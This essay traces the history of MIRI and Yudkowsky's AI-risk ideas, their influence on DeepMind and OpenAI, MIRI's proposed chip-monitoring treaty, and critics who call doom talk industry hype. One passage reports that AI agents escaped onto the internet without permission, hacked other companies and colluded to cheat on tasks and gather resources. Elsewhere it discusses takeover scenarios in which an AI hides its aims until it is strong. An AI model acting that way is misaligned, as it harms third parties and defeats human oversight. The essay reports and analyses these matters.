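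Several people involved have described these events, so there is little doubt that fear of DeepMind under Google helped create OpenAI. It is less clear how much of Musk's motive was fear and how much was anger at losing DeepMind. In these accounts, the institute influenced him indirectly, through DeepMind.

### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

Altman credited Yudkowsky with a more direct influence. On 3 February 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he tweeted that in his opinion Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He wrote that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable would discuss AGI, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

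Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky. Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) reprints a news article that raises this possibility, and two months before the tweet Yudkowsky had publicly blamed people like Altman for the coming end of humanity. The tweet is still evidence, because Altman was there when OpenAI began and can say what influenced him, though he did not explain how Yudkowsky was critical to its founding. On DeepMind, Altman was repeating what others had told him, but his claim agrees with the *Times* account. His claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone is a doubtful opinion.

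Yudkowsky regards OpenAI as a disaster. In an interview excerpted on the quotation site Quotewise, he recalled that it came out of a conference on what to do about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and called it "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He thought its founders feared that a secret elite would get AI, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it safely, and that openness would only speed everybody up. He also said that after OpenAI's creation he cried by himself late at night, thinking that humanity would not rise above itself "even here at the very end". Some readers vaguely recall him admitting that his own work made the situation worse.

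Altman kept talking to the institute's people. Around the time of the tweet, he sent a draft of OpenAI's essay "Planning for AGI and beyond" to Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, and Soares sent back comments. Soares thought Altman cut or reworded passages to allow for more views, but did not engage with the arguments enough to change his own mind about anything important.

### Did the warnings speed up AGI?

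Anyone who warns that AGI could kill everyone also implies that it is possible and would be extraordinarily powerful. Most people who hear this will do nothing, and some will worry or send money. But if the warning makes a thousand people more careful and leads three to start laboratories, those three may have more effect.

The institute also gave founders a reason to think that they should build AGI themselves. DeepMind's founders accepted Yudkowsky's idea that a careful group should get there first. But they rejected his condition that the group must know how to make the AI safe before starting, a condition Legg had already rejected in 2008.

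The institute also did not see contact with AGI builders as a danger at the time. When GiveWell (2011) asked the institute's staff that February for signs that outsiders took them seriously, they mentioned that Google's AGI team had hired a friend of the community and might soon hire another.

Still, the institute cannot have caused most of the acceleration. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto showed how well a neural network could recognise objects. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind then bid up to $44 million for the three of them. Nothing connects Hinton's result or the larger companies' bids with Yudkowsky, and Google and its rivals would have invested heavily in AI without him. DeepMind might have started later or with less money. It is harder to imagine OpenAI without him, because Musk founded it in reaction to DeepMind's sale.

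The other reading is that the warnings made the companies more careful than they would have been. The best evidence is DeepMind's sale to Google, in which the founders turned down a larger payout from Facebook because it would not accept their safety conditions. Founders who had never heard the warnings would have been unlikely to do that. But the conditions did not hold up well. Mallaby acknowledges that Hassabis has not fully kept the military condition, according to TBPN Digest, and Hassabis told him that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward.

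The companies also sped one another up. According to Mallaby, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Five months after the release, Hassabis told him that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". By then, people who had worried about AI for years were running three of the leading laboratories.

The warnings therefore probably made AI development both faster and safer, though the extra speed is easier to see in the record than the extra safety. One reason is that a careful company can always point to a less careful one. In the 2008 thread Carl Shulman, one of the institute's researchers, granted that it can make sense to cut back on precautions to beat a more reckless rival, but added that the argument "goes wrong when it is used in a biased fashion". Musk later said that Google could not be trusted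 with AGI, and Amodei left OpenAI because he thought it had become too commercial. Each then helped start another company to build AGI.

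## From solving the problem to calling for a halt, 2011–2026

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend the institute. His colleagues agreed with the decision, but he took sole responsibility for the reasons. He expected the institute's theories to have no effect on the risk of human extinction, and he thought that if they did have one, they would increase the risk.

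The institute still planned to solve safety first and then build a superintelligence, or help somebody else build one. Karnofsky imagined the plan going perfectly, so that the institute had an AGI and a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if somebody then switched the AGI on. The programmers might have translated their values into code badly, or translated them well and overlooked something terrible in them. The AI's picture of the world might also be wrong in a way that would show only after it had changed a great deal. The institute said that small errors would be fatal, and Karnofsky thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

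### An AI that only answers questions

Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can ignore it, and nothing in the program's design would lead it to deceive anyone. Karnofsky called this kind of program a *tool*, as opposed to an *agent*, which does the same calculation and then carries out the best-scoring action itself. He believed that in nearly all existing software, programmers could separate the calculation from the action and leave out the action. An AGI in tool mode might help its makers work out how to build a safe agent.

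Supporters of the institute had given Karnofsky several reasons why building AGI as a tool rather than an agent would not work. Some said AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, which would have to be an agent. He answered that the process could stop after a fixed number of rounds and produce another tool. Others said people racing for power would build agents anyway. Karnofsky replied that a programmer reckless enough to do that would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness either, so the world would need security measures to stop such people. MIRI reached much the same position eleven years later.

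Yudkowsky had already argued in 2008 that a machine built only to answer questions still needs goals, because it has to decide how to think and what to find out. Karnofsky found this vague. In the longer reply he posted that June, Yudkowsky argued that a plan for curing cancer is not easy to check the way a route is, because it has more consequences than anyone could read through. The tool must therefore choose which ones to display. Choosing well requires knowing what people care about, which is a large part of the Friendly AI problem.

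Both men were partly right. The first widely used language models resembled the tool Karnofsky had described, since they answered questions and left people to act on the answers. Then companies turned them into agents, because agents are more useful and the companies were racing each other.

Karnofsky also doubted that AGI would arrive in one jump. He expected specialised AI to change the world so much beforehand that any theory written in 2012 would be obsolete. He had compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet existed. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem irrelevant. The distinction has lasted, under the name of alignment, but AI companies have made little use of the theory the institute was then developing.

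### Evidence of competence

The rest of the review dealt with the institute itself. Karnofsky had seen no impressive person endorse its specific views. Its supporters pointed to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he had watched both speak at Singularity Summits and thought they disagreed with the institute. He enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on rationality but did not think they proved their author was unusually rational, just as good essays on basketball would not prove their author could play.

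Karnofsky also complained that the staff spent most of their time on things other than AI. A year earlier, staff members had told GiveWell that the institute's president, Michael Vassar, was planning a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts who would sort out the research on subjects such as diet. Karnofsky also held the 2009 theft against the institute. He concluded that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than giving it.

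Muehlhauser, the executive director, read a draft and wrote that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or wrong but not yet answered "in clear argumentative writing". He put the argument about tools in the second group. Karnofsky counted the reply in the institute's favour. Four years later Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, began to fund the institute.

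### A new name and a mathematical programme

Muehlhauser had taken over in 2011, and the institute had already begun publishing a strategic plan and monthly reports. In 2012 it moved its rationality training into a separate charity and sold the Summit to Singularity University. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky later told Scientific American that he had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had taken on too many incompatible meanings. The old name was also easy to confuse with Singularity University.

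MIRI was left with its research. It describes its work from 2013 to 2018 as foundational mathematics, and it ran workshops for visiting researchers and funded similar groups around the world.

One problem the institute studied comes from the idea of a seed AI, which must decide whether its next version is safe to switch on. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked on a simplified case in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

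A hypothetical program controls a dam and may open the gates only after proving, from a fixed set of logical rules, that the town below will not flood. Its goal is to hand control to a faster program with the same rules and restriction. The new program will face situations the old one has not analyzed, so the old one cannot approve its decisions one by one. The old program needs a general guarantee that any action the rules prove safe really is safe.

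The rules cannot provide that guarantee. If they could, they would prove even the sentence "if the rules prove that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5." Since they already prove that 2 + 2 is not 5, they would then also prove that they never prove 2 + 2 = 5, and therefore that they never contradict themselves. But the logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, which gave the paper its title, extends this result to every statement, including statements about floods. The rules can prove "if the rules prove this statement, it is true" only when they can already prove the statement itself.

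The old program therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons as well as it does, even if the successor is sound. It can approve one with weaker rules, because stronger rules can be used to prove weaker ones sound. But then each generation must reason from weaker rules than the last, while a seed AI is supposed to get better each time. A program that started with ten sets of rules, each able to prove the next one sound, would run out after nine successors.

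MIRI's later work used probability in place of proof. *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and a reasoner that uses it comes to trust its own future estimates. The method is far too slow to run on any real computer.

MIRI's mathematics was respectable, but it concerned AI that acted only on proofs, which nobody was building. Companies were training neural networks, whose reasoning nobody could write down as a set of rules. MIRI argued that people who could not solve the simplified problem did not understand the real one. That may well be true, but solving the simplified problem would still have left most of the work to do.

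### "Largely failed"

By 2017 MIRI's leaders thought smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. They began a second line of research that involved much more engineering, and from 2018 they kept most new work private. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who by then ran MIRI, wrote that this push had "largely failed", according to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update. The leaders had also lost hope that other researchers would solve the problem in time.

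The secrecy makes this verdict hard to assess. Outsiders could not see which ideas had failed, so they could not learn from them or argue that MIRI had given up too early. One reader of MIRI's update worried that MIRI had treated its own framing of the problem as the only one and had inferred from its own lack of progress that everyone's efforts were doomed. The reader pointed out that scientific problems often look hopeless until somebody suddenly solves them.

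On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard".

Yudkowsky suggested that people measure their work by how much it improves humanity's odds of survival, with each doubling of the odds counting the same. Raising the odds from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 counts as much as raising them from 1:1 to 2:1. On this measure, people who expect to fail still have a reason to work, and a reason to avoid desperate schemes, since most of them make the odds worse. In 2000 he had thought that near-certain doom justified gambling on any kind of Singularity, but in 2022, when he thought doom was about as certain, he told people not to gamble.

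That June he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gave his reasons at length. The main one was still that alignment has to work on the first attempt with an AI powerful enough to kill everyone.

### Shut it down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky did not sign it, because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted governments to track every advanced chip sold and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training, whereas in 2000 he had wanted to build AI quickly because he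 feared a war.

MIRI's staff followed him. In the 2024 update, MIRI made policy and communications its top priority. A few months later, in a paper on its communications strategy, MIRI said its objective was to persuade major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". It noted that politicians usually compromise, but argued that only a shutdown would be enough.

MIRI reported an even bigger change in a footnote to the update. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They thought humanity should first make people smarter, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people. Yudkowsky had liked this idea in 2002 but expected it to take too long, and a halt would provide the time it needed.

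The change went badly for some of MIRI's mathematicians. A commenter on the June newsletter from MIRI (2024) reported that several who had left still had no institution to work in, and that the network they had set up had received only small grants.

### The book and its critics

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out in September 2025. In a passage quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, they limit the title's claim to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that somebody had to say what was happening and see how the world responded.

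MIRI's staff had written a shorter version of the case that year, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which largely restates Yudkowsky's 2003 argument. It first argues that AI will not stop at human ability, citing the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. It concludes that a sufficiently aggressive policy could still prevent a catastrophe.

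The book's main addition is its account of how companies now make AI. They train a network on vast amounts of data until it performs well, but they don't design its goals and can't read them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to alchemy.

The book became a bestseller. A post with the same title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), marked its first anniversary ("So8res" is Soares's screen name). The post lists admirers as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of the book in Congress. MIRI says several members told it the book had affected their thinking, but that it is too early to know whether they will act.

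The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) noted that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer also conceded that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. A commenter on MIRI's communications strategy made a more damaging criticism, because it concerned AI itself. Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving seed AI, had mocked neural networks, and had played down the importance of computing power. He was wrong about all three. These mistakes do not undermine the claim that intelligence does not bring good goals, but they are a good reason to discount his confidence about how events will unfold.

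In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book offers hardly any empirical evidence. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a stake in the answer. One reader replied that a sound argument about a future danger does not need evidence that the danger has already happened, and complained that when experiments do produce bad behaviour, critics dismiss them as artificial.

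In 2026, evidence came from outside the laboratory. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet without permission and later hacked other companies, while groups of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These incidents strongly support the claim that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted. They fit less well with Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that behaves perfectly until it is strong enough to win, because people caught these agents while they were weak. MIRI can answer that people only catch the agents that fail. That answer may be correct, but it makes the theory very hard to test, which is what the critics complained of in their title.

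### A treaty that counts chips

Meanwhile, MIRI's governance team had been working out how a halt could operate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would begin with the United States and China, with other countries joining later, and last until people could develop AI without risking catastrophe.

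Software is hard to inspect, so the draft concentrates on chips. Nearly all the advanced ones pass through a few companies. NVIDIA designs most of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and TSMC's essential machines come only from the Dutch firm ASML. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), every group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to move into a monitored building. Limits on training apply on top of that. An H100 does roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running flat out would reach the limits in these times:

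| Operations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^22 | Report it, and get approval from US and Chinese inspectors | About a week |
| More than 10^23, spent on further training of an existing model | Banned | About ten weeks |
| More than 10^24 | Banned | About two years |

A university laboratory that kept its chips outside the monitored buildings would therefore need about two years to break the main ban. By 2025 companies had already trained about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, with more than 10^25 operations, ten times the limit.

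The draft treaty's weak point is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. In a December 2025 analysis, MIRI's governance team suggested that the computing needed to match an existing model might fall by a factor of 60 each year. If so, a result that takes 6 × 10^25 operations now would take 10^24 a year later, and the treaty would allow it. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Its precedent is a 1946 American law that made some nuclear knowledge secret from the moment anybody discovered it. Inspectors would find this research much harder to monitor than warehouses full of chips.

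Countries could impose sanctions on anyone trying to build a superintelligence and, as a last resort, use targeted cyberattacks or military force. They would have to limit the damage and stop when the project stopped. A member could withdraw after 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build a superintelligence.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), a conference version of the proposal, concedes that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI expects countries to approach the agreement in steps, beginning with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Some readers objected that the treaty has no plan for ending the halt. Others thought it reasonable to leave that to the treaty's governing body, which could relax the rules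 once there was good evidence that a system was safe.

### What changed Yudkowsky's mind about bans

In 2000 Yudkowsky told Singularitarians to oppose regulation of AI and evade it if necessary. By 2016, when John Horgan asked him in Scientific American what he would do as king of the world, he no longer held that view, but he still could not see how any reasonable law could delay AI for long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous." He said the obvious thing would be a Manhattan Project on an island, with salaries matching those at the best hedge funds, where researchers could work on AGI without publishing results that would help everyone else.

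In September 2025 MIRI also rejected the idea of replacing all other projects with one tightly controlled international project, writing that by far the most likely result would still be that everyone dies. In 2012 Karnofsky had said nearly the same about the institute's own plan.

Yudkowsky still believes that intelligence does not by itself lead to good goals, that few possible goals are good, and that the first powerful AI may determine everything that follows. He also still thinks somebody will build one if nobody intervenes. He no longer believes that a small, careful group could make it safe in time.

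He also changed his mind about whether a ban could work, and the world had changed too. In 2010 the institute had still seen AI as mainly a software problem. By 2023 the leading companies needed thousands of specialised chips to train a model, and governments can count chips. The treaty relies so heavily on counting them that it would probably have missed Yudkowsky's own project, and it would not stop people who could build AI the way he had expected. He had planned to run his seed AI for a few days on the best supercomputer he could rent, which in 2000 would have meant thousands of times fewer operations than the amount the treaty monitors.

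He can prefer a treaty without thinking it likely. Suppose the chance of solving alignment in time is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a treaty that holds is 1 in 50. The treaty is then twenty times as likely to succeed, even though it would almost certainly fail. Critics who put the chance of solving alignment at 1 in 2 can accept the same reasoning and reach the opposite conclusion.

### The campaign in 2026

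MIRI (2025) planned to write less in 2026 and help others warn their own audiences. It still launched AI StopWatch, a channel for daily AI news and commentary, and compiled a memo of Chinese statements to show that China is willing to negotiate. MIRI wrote this autumn that the global conversation about AI had begun, after several incidents with rogue AI and calls for a possible slowdown from company chiefs and more than a thousand employees. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, an essay for the news site Zeteo, Soares (2026) urged people to act on the warning signs at once. Zeteo paired it with a sceptical essay by the technology critic Paris Marx.

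In November MIRI began an advertising campaign, donotaccept.ai, with a video meant for cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, rcc (2026) welcomed the campaign but doubted that it would persuade anyone new. The video says that superintelligence threatens everything people love, but does not define superintelligence or explain why it would kill anyone. Another reader thought the video was good enough, since many people already distrust AI companies.

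MIRI now asks Americans to tell their representatives that they want an international pause. It also asks them to pledge to join a march in Washington that will take place only if 100,000 people sign up.

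## What the history shows about the claim that AI doom talk is industry hype, 2023–2026

Many people who distrust AI companies as much as MIRI does still reject MIRI's warnings because they think the warnings help the companies. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, journalists began to describe fear of AI as advertising. Altman had written in "Planning for AGI and beyond", the essay whose draft he sent to Soares, that reaching a world with superintelligence was perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* used the sentence "The paranoia is the marketing" to explain why the head of a company would write this.

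Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and taught Altman at Stanford, accused the companies of lobbying. According to Business Insider, he said in 2023 that some large technology firms were creating fear of human extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" models, which anybody can download and change. A safety licence costing $20 million, for example, would hardly matter to a company that spends a billion dollars on a model, but it might force a group that gives its models away to stop. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets the government to write rules in its favour.

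David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used that phrase in late 2026, according to Axios. He was attacking Amodei's proposal for outside testing of the leading companies' models and government power to block risky training.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that talk of AI doom is a distraction. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) has a chapter on "doomers", who expect AI to kill everyone, and "boosters", who expect it to make everyone rich. On KQED radio they described the two as flip sides of the same coin. According to a 2025 net.wars review of the book, they think both camps ignore the harm AI is doing now, and that doomers frighten people with "fake scenarios". In a passage quoted by the design magazine Eye, they write that people worried about humanity's future ought to be "working as hard as possible to build political will to decarbonise".

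Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement they now criticise, argue that ideology helps drive the race to build AGI. Their 2024 paper uses the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism (the community around LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism, which gives overriding weight to the far future. Torres summarises the argument in *TESCREAL*, writing that these overlapping movements promised a utopia of "posthumans" spread across the universe, and that companies are racing to build AGI because that utopia probably needs it. Torres and Gebru trace the movement's roots to twentieth-century eugenics. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, in Truthdig, Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profit, but says this is only part of the explanation.

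The science journalist Adam Becker also thinks that the people he criticises mean what they say. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) begins with Yudkowsky's ideas (Farrell, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, 2025). In an interview (Hendrix, *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, 2025), Becker called Silicon Valley's leaders "true believers" whose faith persuades them that their own interests coincide with humanity's. His review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared in *The Atlantic* under the title "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", a term for people who sincerely help somebody else's cause without noticing.

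Ng was talking about large companies, but Torres attacks the Singularity Institute by name, and Becker goes after its founder. Between them, the critics make four claims that people often run together:

- AI companies invented the fear.
- The fear and the wish to build AGI came from the same movement.
- Talk of vast danger brings money and attention even to a group with nothing to sell.
- Companies now use the fear for their own ends.

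Someone can accept any of these and reject the rest.

### The dates

The fear of AI doom is older than DeepMind (founded in 2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021), so none of them can have invented it. Good doubted in 1970 that an off switch would be enough, and in 2003 Yudkowsky was arguing with Hibbard about an AI that would replace people with tiny mannequins. By Altman's own account, Yudkowsky influenced the companies.

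Gebru and Torres, who have no wish to flatter the institute, remember events in the same order. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 discussion, Gebru said she first heard the argument more than ten years earlier, when the people making it were on the fringe of AI. Many researchers laughed at Musk for comparing AI to the devil. Torres, who was still active in the movement then, recalled a "huge struggle" to interest people like Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern neural networks. If the industry had been spreading the fear, that struggle would not have been necessary.

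Ng could answer that he meant 2023, when companies were frightening politicians who had never thought about the subject. Neither Good's work nor the institute's early history can settle whether companies spread the fear in that way.

A more careful version of the claim, that people who wanted to build AGI invented the fear whether or not they had a company, is much closer to the truth. Good urged people to build the machine early, and Yudkowsky worked out his argument while trying to design one. But someone inventing a danger to promote his own project would not normally conclude that he must put it off, as Yudkowsky did. He had to admit that he was not ready to write the code he had been raising money for.

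### One movement, opposite conclusions

The institute's documents from 2000 mostly support Torres and Gebru on the shared origin. Yudkowsky's plan offered a rescue from nanowar and an end to death, and he posted it to the Extropians, whose movement is the first E in TESCREAL. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of long-term predictions about AI, similarly finds that the singularitarian movement went out of fashion but profoundly influenced how technical experts think about AGI.

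Torres's best evidence is more recent. Their Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* quotes a footnote from MIRI's 2024 strategy update that calls it "tragic" if humanity never builds smarter-than-human systems. MIRI wanted people to build them once they knew how to do it safely. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about one another and had fun, "I would ultimately make that trade-off." He added that this is not the choice people face. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he did not mind a better organism replacing him, but said, "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better."

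These remarks are close to what he wrote in 2000 about the "Shiva-Singularity", a superintelligence that kills everyone and might still be worth building. He assumed then that any such mind would be better than the people it replaced. He now asks for minds that care about one another and enjoy themselves, and expects that a superintelligence built with current methods would do neither. So between 2000 and 2003 he changed his mind about what a superintelligence would be like, but he still seems to think that a good enough one could be worth humanity's life.

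Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding this from readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A reviewer for Arc, who thinks dismissing the book's argument would be a mistake, agrees that they play down their transhumanism to build a broad coalition. Yudkowsky's own rule from 2000 allowed such omissions unless they would later feel like a lie. The book may satisfy a narrow reading of that rule because MIRI's footnote is public, but a reader who joins the campaign to save the human species and then finds the remark about the trade-off could reasonably feel misled.

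The charge of eugenics is harder to judge. Torres distinguishes an older kind, which tried to control who had children, from a newer one that would use technology to improve people or replace them with something superior. On Torres's definition, nearly all transhumanism is eugenics. Torres also notes that Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Yudkowsky has publicly wondered whether having ordinary human children would be ethical if transhuman ones were an option, so there is some connection. But the institute's plan in 2000 was to write software, which had little to do with heredity.

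In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative when it covers both the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who calls developing AI a moral obligation, and Yudkowsky, who would bomb data centres to prevent it. Torres replies that the two camps share a vision of the future and mostly disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Yudkowsky's own life is a good example. He hoped for much the same future in 2000 and in 2023, but he went from wanting to build AGI as fast as possible to wanting a treaty to stop it, because he had changed his estimate of the danger. Torres is therefore right that one movement can produce both positions. But this also means you can infer little about what people want done from their membership in the movement, and nothing about whose estimate is right.

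The movement did not produce modern AI by itself, either. Gebru says that the method came from Hinton, Bengio and other neural-network researchers, who were outside the movement for decades. She says the present companies formed when the two groups merged, with the movement supplying much of the ambition.

Good's 1965 paper already contained both the hope and the fear, more than 25 years before the Extropians' mailing list. Perhaps no movement is needed to connect them, since anybody who imagines a machine that does everything better than people do is likely to think of both soon.

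### Money and attention

Gebru calls this cause a "secular religion" and argues that billionaires fund it because its followers tell them humanity needs their minds and money, and don't ask them to give up their wealth to people alive today. Her example is Musk, who she says can treat a racial discrimination case at his factory as a small matter compared with the fate of the species.

Much of the institute's donor list fits this. Thiel, Tallinn and the cryptocurrency donors could all expect an important role in a story about saving humanity with technology. The New Statesman (2025) emphasizes Thiel's early funding in a hostile review that calls Yudkowsky "not a serious person". But Thiel first gave after Yudkowsky had changed his mind, so Thiel's money can explain how the message spread but not why Yudkowsky adopted it.

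Funding for AI safety as a whole is much larger. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment. The $14.7 million it had given MIRI by 2022 is about 4% of that, so most of the money went to groups with a less frightening message or with work that funders could assess more easily. The total is a large sum, and a career in AI safety can now be comfortable. But Torres cites an estimate that companies would spend about $1.5 trillion on the race to superintelligence in 2025 alone. That figure probably includes much ordinary AI spending. Even if only a hundredth of it went on the race, that would be about 45 times as much as Open Philanthropy's grants, so someone who only wanted money would do better to build AI than to warn about it.

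Gebru's explanation also predicts that rich supporters will lose interest once the message is that nobody, however brilliant, should build the machine. MIRI's gifts did fall after it began to say this, though it had savings and less need to ask. Torres mentions another sign that its staff believe the message: the charity does not match employees' retirement contributions, since it doubts that they will live to retire. (This also saves the charity money.)

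Bender and Hanna are more concerned about attention. AlgorithmWatch similarly complains that treating superintelligence as humanity's destiny makes it seem more urgent than democratic government, the environment or holding companies to account. Gebru recalls Hinton telling CNN that her worries about language models, some of which had led Google to fire her, were minuscule compared with his. The institute's history contains little evidence on whether doom talk diverts attention in this way, because for most of that history hardly anybody was listening. However, its Summit and LessWrong did show that talk about the end of the world could attract an audience before there was any product to promote.

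### What companies do with the fear now

Under Ng's theory, the largest companies have the most reason to talk about extinction, but most of their leaders did not do so in 2023 and 2024. Satya Nadella of Microsoft largely dismissed the idea, and Musk was the only head of a very large technology company to say outright that AI might wipe people out. The warnings came mostly from newer companies trying to build AGI. In May 2023, Altman and about 375 others signed a statement about "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He had also said that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". Amodei put the chance that things go "really really badly" at 25%, according to Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*.

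Talk of AI doom is a strange way to sell AI to customers, who may prefer a safer supplier. It makes more sense as a message to investors, who hear that the technology is enormously powerful, or to politicians, who hear that only careful experts should have it. A Religion News Service review of Becker's book and *The AI Con* compares such talk to anti-war films that end up glorifying war. Visions of an AI apocalypse can make the technology look inevitable, so some listeners decide they should be the ones to build it.

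Something like this certainly happened when OpenAI was founded. Gebru sees a pattern in Musk's career. He warned of catastrophe when Google bought DeepMind, and then helped to start OpenAI. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause after Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and then started xAI. The pattern is suspicious, but Musk could be using fear to hold back his rivals, really afraid of AI in anyone's hands except his own, or both.

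Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) takes the people worried about AI seriously and says "they mean the words they use", but also says that a powerful technology elite amplifies them. Regulatory capture can happen without anyone lying. Amodei could believe every word of his proposal while Anthropic's lawyers handled the new rules more easily than a smaller rival's could. His proposal would bind Anthropic too, which is a point in its favor, but Ng's point was that the same rules cost some companies more than others. The history of the SL4 mailing list can't show whether Sacks is right. That would require knowing what the final rules would cost each company, which rules the companies oppose in private, and whether they keep supporting the rules after losing business.

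The history shows that the companies' demands differ from MIRI's. A firm might want a licensing system that keeps its competitors out, but it would hardly want MIRI's treaty, which would ban training any model as large as GPT-4. A critic who thinks AI companies are behind the call for such a treaty has to explain why they would fund a ban on their main product.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

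Philosophers call judging a belief by its origin the *genetic fallacy*. Suppose a baker tells you that the rival bakery has rat poison in its flour. He wants your business, which is a reason not to simply believe him, but you would still want to test the flour before eating the bread.

The origin of a claim does matter when you are relying on somebody's word. Suppose the arguments alone persuade you that there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone. Then you hear a warning from someone who, you think, would be 90% likely to give it if the danger were real and 30% likely if it were not. The warning should raise your estimate to 25%, because it is three times as likely if the danger is real. If you later discover that he has been predicting the end of the world for decades and would have warned you in either case, your estimate should go back to 10%. It should not fall to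 zero, because a warning he would have given either way is not evidence for or against the danger.

Critics who study Yudkowsky's past can at most weaken trust in him. A reader who believed him because he seemed clever or disinterested should believe him less after learning of his 2000 plan to build AGI, but would still have to address his argument that intelligence does not bring good goals.

Torres finds Yudkowsky's hopes for the future monstrous but agrees with him that a superintelligence nobody can control would probably annihilate everyone. Torres thinks superintelligence is a long way off, but still demands a permanent ban on it because they don't believe anybody could control it. Another review, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, begins by setting aside the authors and the cultural moment, on the grounds that the only question that matters is whether the claim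 is correct.

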